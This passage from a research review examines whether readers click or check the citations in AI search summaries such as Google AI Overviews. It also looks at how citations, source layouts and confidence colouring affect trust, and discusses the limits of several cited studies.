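The 1 per cent is an estimate, because the researchers didn't see the pages the users saw. They ran each search again in April and assumed that any summary they got had also appeared in March. But even if half of those pages had shown no summary in March, the rate would only double, to 2 per cent. They also counted clicks on only the first three sources, so they missed clicks on any others that users opened after pressing "Show all". On the other hand, if a page appeared both in the summary and among the ordinary results, they counted every click on it as a click on the summary.

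People can also check a claim without clicking on its source, for example by searching again, and many searches don't need a check. Users who do click may want to read more rather than check the claim.

Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, so the type of search might explain the difference between 8 and 15 per cent. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same Pew data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. After accounting for the wording of the search and each person's habits, they found that the odds of clicking a result were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared, at least for short searches that weren't questions. They caution that this kind of data can't show that the summary caused the difference.

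Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, gave volunteers a browser extension that hid AI Overviews from 374 of them, chosen at random, and left Google unchanged for 396 others. Over two weeks in January and February 2026, searches that triggered an Overview averaged 0.38 clicks on outside websites when people could see it and 0.61 when they couldn't, so Overviews reduced clicks by 38 per cent. A later abstract by Agarwal (2026) gives the reduction as 39.8 per cent. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. More than 95 per cent of participants in both groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, and those without Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

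This is strong evidence that people read a summary instead of web pages, but it doesn't measure how often they check the summary, because Agarwal and Sen counted clicks anywhere on the results page. When an Overview appeared, 28 per cent of their participants' searches led to at least one outside click, compared with about 9 per cent of visits in the Pew data. Agarwal and Sen recruited active desktop computer users, so Pew's 1 per cent may not hold for every group.

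People who were comfortable with AI tools relied on the summaries most. When the Overview was visible, they made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than other people. When the extension hid it, the difference almost disappeared.

Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. This group made 0.36 outside clicks per conversation, while people with ordinary Google made 0.52 per search, even though a conversation could contain several questions. But many participants dropped out of this group or found ways around the extension, and those who stayed may have been most content with a chatbot's answers.

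### What citations do to trust

Even if few readers open the sources, citations may affect how much they believe the answer. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative. Two later experiments support this warning, with some qualifications.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a plain number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the text of the answer. Others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about baking. Even the relevant pages had not informed the answer, because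 they were found after ChatGPT wrote it.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did. The analysis comparing zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so its p-value makes the result look more certain than it is.

Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. This is hard to explain, because the two kinds look identical unless the reader moves the mouse over the citation number, and participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent. Perhaps people who had once seen an absurd address also distrusted later answers, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

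Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they looked at. Ding and colleagues recorded mouse movements, not visits to the pages, so "looking" at a citation meant seeing its address. The addresses may have put participants off, or participants may have looked because they already had doubts. When they had looked at random citations, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the summary's claim that even random citations raise trust may hold only for readers who don't look at them.

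Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. They used real AI Overviews on nine subjects, including gun control and vaccine schedules, and kept the text the same while varying what surrounded it. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. Broken or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones.

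Links clearly increased trust on three of the nine subjects (inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI) and had no clear effect on the other six. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. Participants who got links also clicked more and spent longer on the answer, so some of them did more than glance at the references.

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether bad links make readers trust an answer less. This may be because the bad links were easier to spot in one experiment than in the other. A link taken from a different question is obviously wrong, while a made-up address can look like a real one.

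Neither experiment measured whether citations helped people recognize false answers. More trust is an improvement if the answer is true. But if links raise a reader's trust from 5 to 6 for true and false answers alike, the reader becomes more confident without getting better at telling them apart. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to plant errors in some answers and count how many of those errors readers catch.

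Readers wouldn't catch every error by opening the source. Even the doctoral students in Huang and colleagues' study often misjudged claims in their own fields before they had help. Participants in the usability study behind DeepTRACE's standard of balance complained about missing viewpoints, and readers may not find those on any of the cited pages.

### Whether helpful answers have good citations

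Liu and colleagues found a negative correlation between citation precision and helpfulness in their audit of four search engines, which suggests that readers would be mistaken to skip checking citations when an answer seems good. Raters scored helpfulness before they judged any citations, so their ratings reflect what an ordinary reader would notice.

Four engines are too few to establish a general rule. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from almost −1 to just above zero. The correlation also weakens from −0.96 to −0.53 when citation recall replaces citation precision. Liu and colleagues had ratings for thousands of individual answers, and correlating those would have been much more informative than correlating four averages.

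The explanation that engines copied from web pages fits Bing Chat better than it fits the other three. Perplexity's sentences were the least similar to their sources, yet its citations were slightly more precise than NeevaAI's and clearly more precise than YouChat's.

The engines' helpfulness scores were so close that raters who looked only at the answers would probably have had little reason to suspect how much the engines differed in citation recall.

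### Layouts and warnings

Developers could also make checking easier. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 Americans to write a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Participants had to use credible and accurate information and send at least four messages to a chatbot that searched the web. One group saw no sources. The other four saw each source's title, website and a snippet of text, in different layouts. The table shows the average number of times each participant hovered over or clicked on a source.

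| Layout | Where the source details appear | Mouse-overs | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button at the start of the answer | 3.8 | 0.85 (highest) |
| Hover card | In a box that opens over the citation | 5.2 | 0.32 (lowest) |
| Footer | Below the answer | 26.7 | In between |
| Sidebar | Beside the sentence with the citation | 24.0 | In between |

The average participant sent nearly five messages, so even the best layout led to only about one click for every five or six answers, and the worst led to one for every fifteen. That is well above the rate in the Pew data, but these participants were told to find credible information.

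The high numbers of mouse-overs are weak evidence of reading, because source cards that are always on the screen take up space and the mouse often crosses them on its way to something else. He and Liu suggest that people who could preview a source felt less need to open it, so fewer clicks aren't necessarily a bad sign. If the preview contained the passage behind the claim, readers could check the claim without opening the source. They couldn't do this with a snippet that only shows what the page is about.

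The sidebar comes closest to showing a quotation beside each claim, as GopherCite did. In He and Liu's study, it was the only layout that increased people's agreement with claims about the topic, which would be worrying if it persuaded them without making them check. But the evidence is weak, because their model includes a separate term for the number of citations. The sidebar's effect therefore appears to be an estimate for an answer with no citations, where the sidebar would be empty. The estimate shrinks as citations are added, although that change isn't statistically significant.

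The layouts made little difference to how credible, relevant or useful people found the chatbot. Of the 48 effects on such opinions that He and Liu report, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. They also asked participants how much they had learned, but didn't test whether the essays were accurate.

Another option is to warn readers about doubtful sentences. Li and Aral tested something similar by colouring parts of an answer orange where the model was supposedly less confident and green where it was supposedly more confident. Colouring reduced trust and willingness to share, most of all when people saw only orange. No group saw only green, so the experiment doesn't show that a sign of high confidence reduces trust, though Li and Aral write that colouring has this effect "whether that confidence is high or low".

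A warning on unsupported sentences would be based on a comparison with the source, not on the model's confidence as these colours are. It should lower trust in the marked sentences without changing trust in the rest. Li and Aral measured trust in the whole answer, so their results can't show whether readers would trust only the marked sentences less.

In the study, people who saw the colours clicked less and spent less time on the answer than people who saw plain text. If readers react the same way to warnings that a source may not support a claim, they will leave without opening the source, some of them because of a false alarm.
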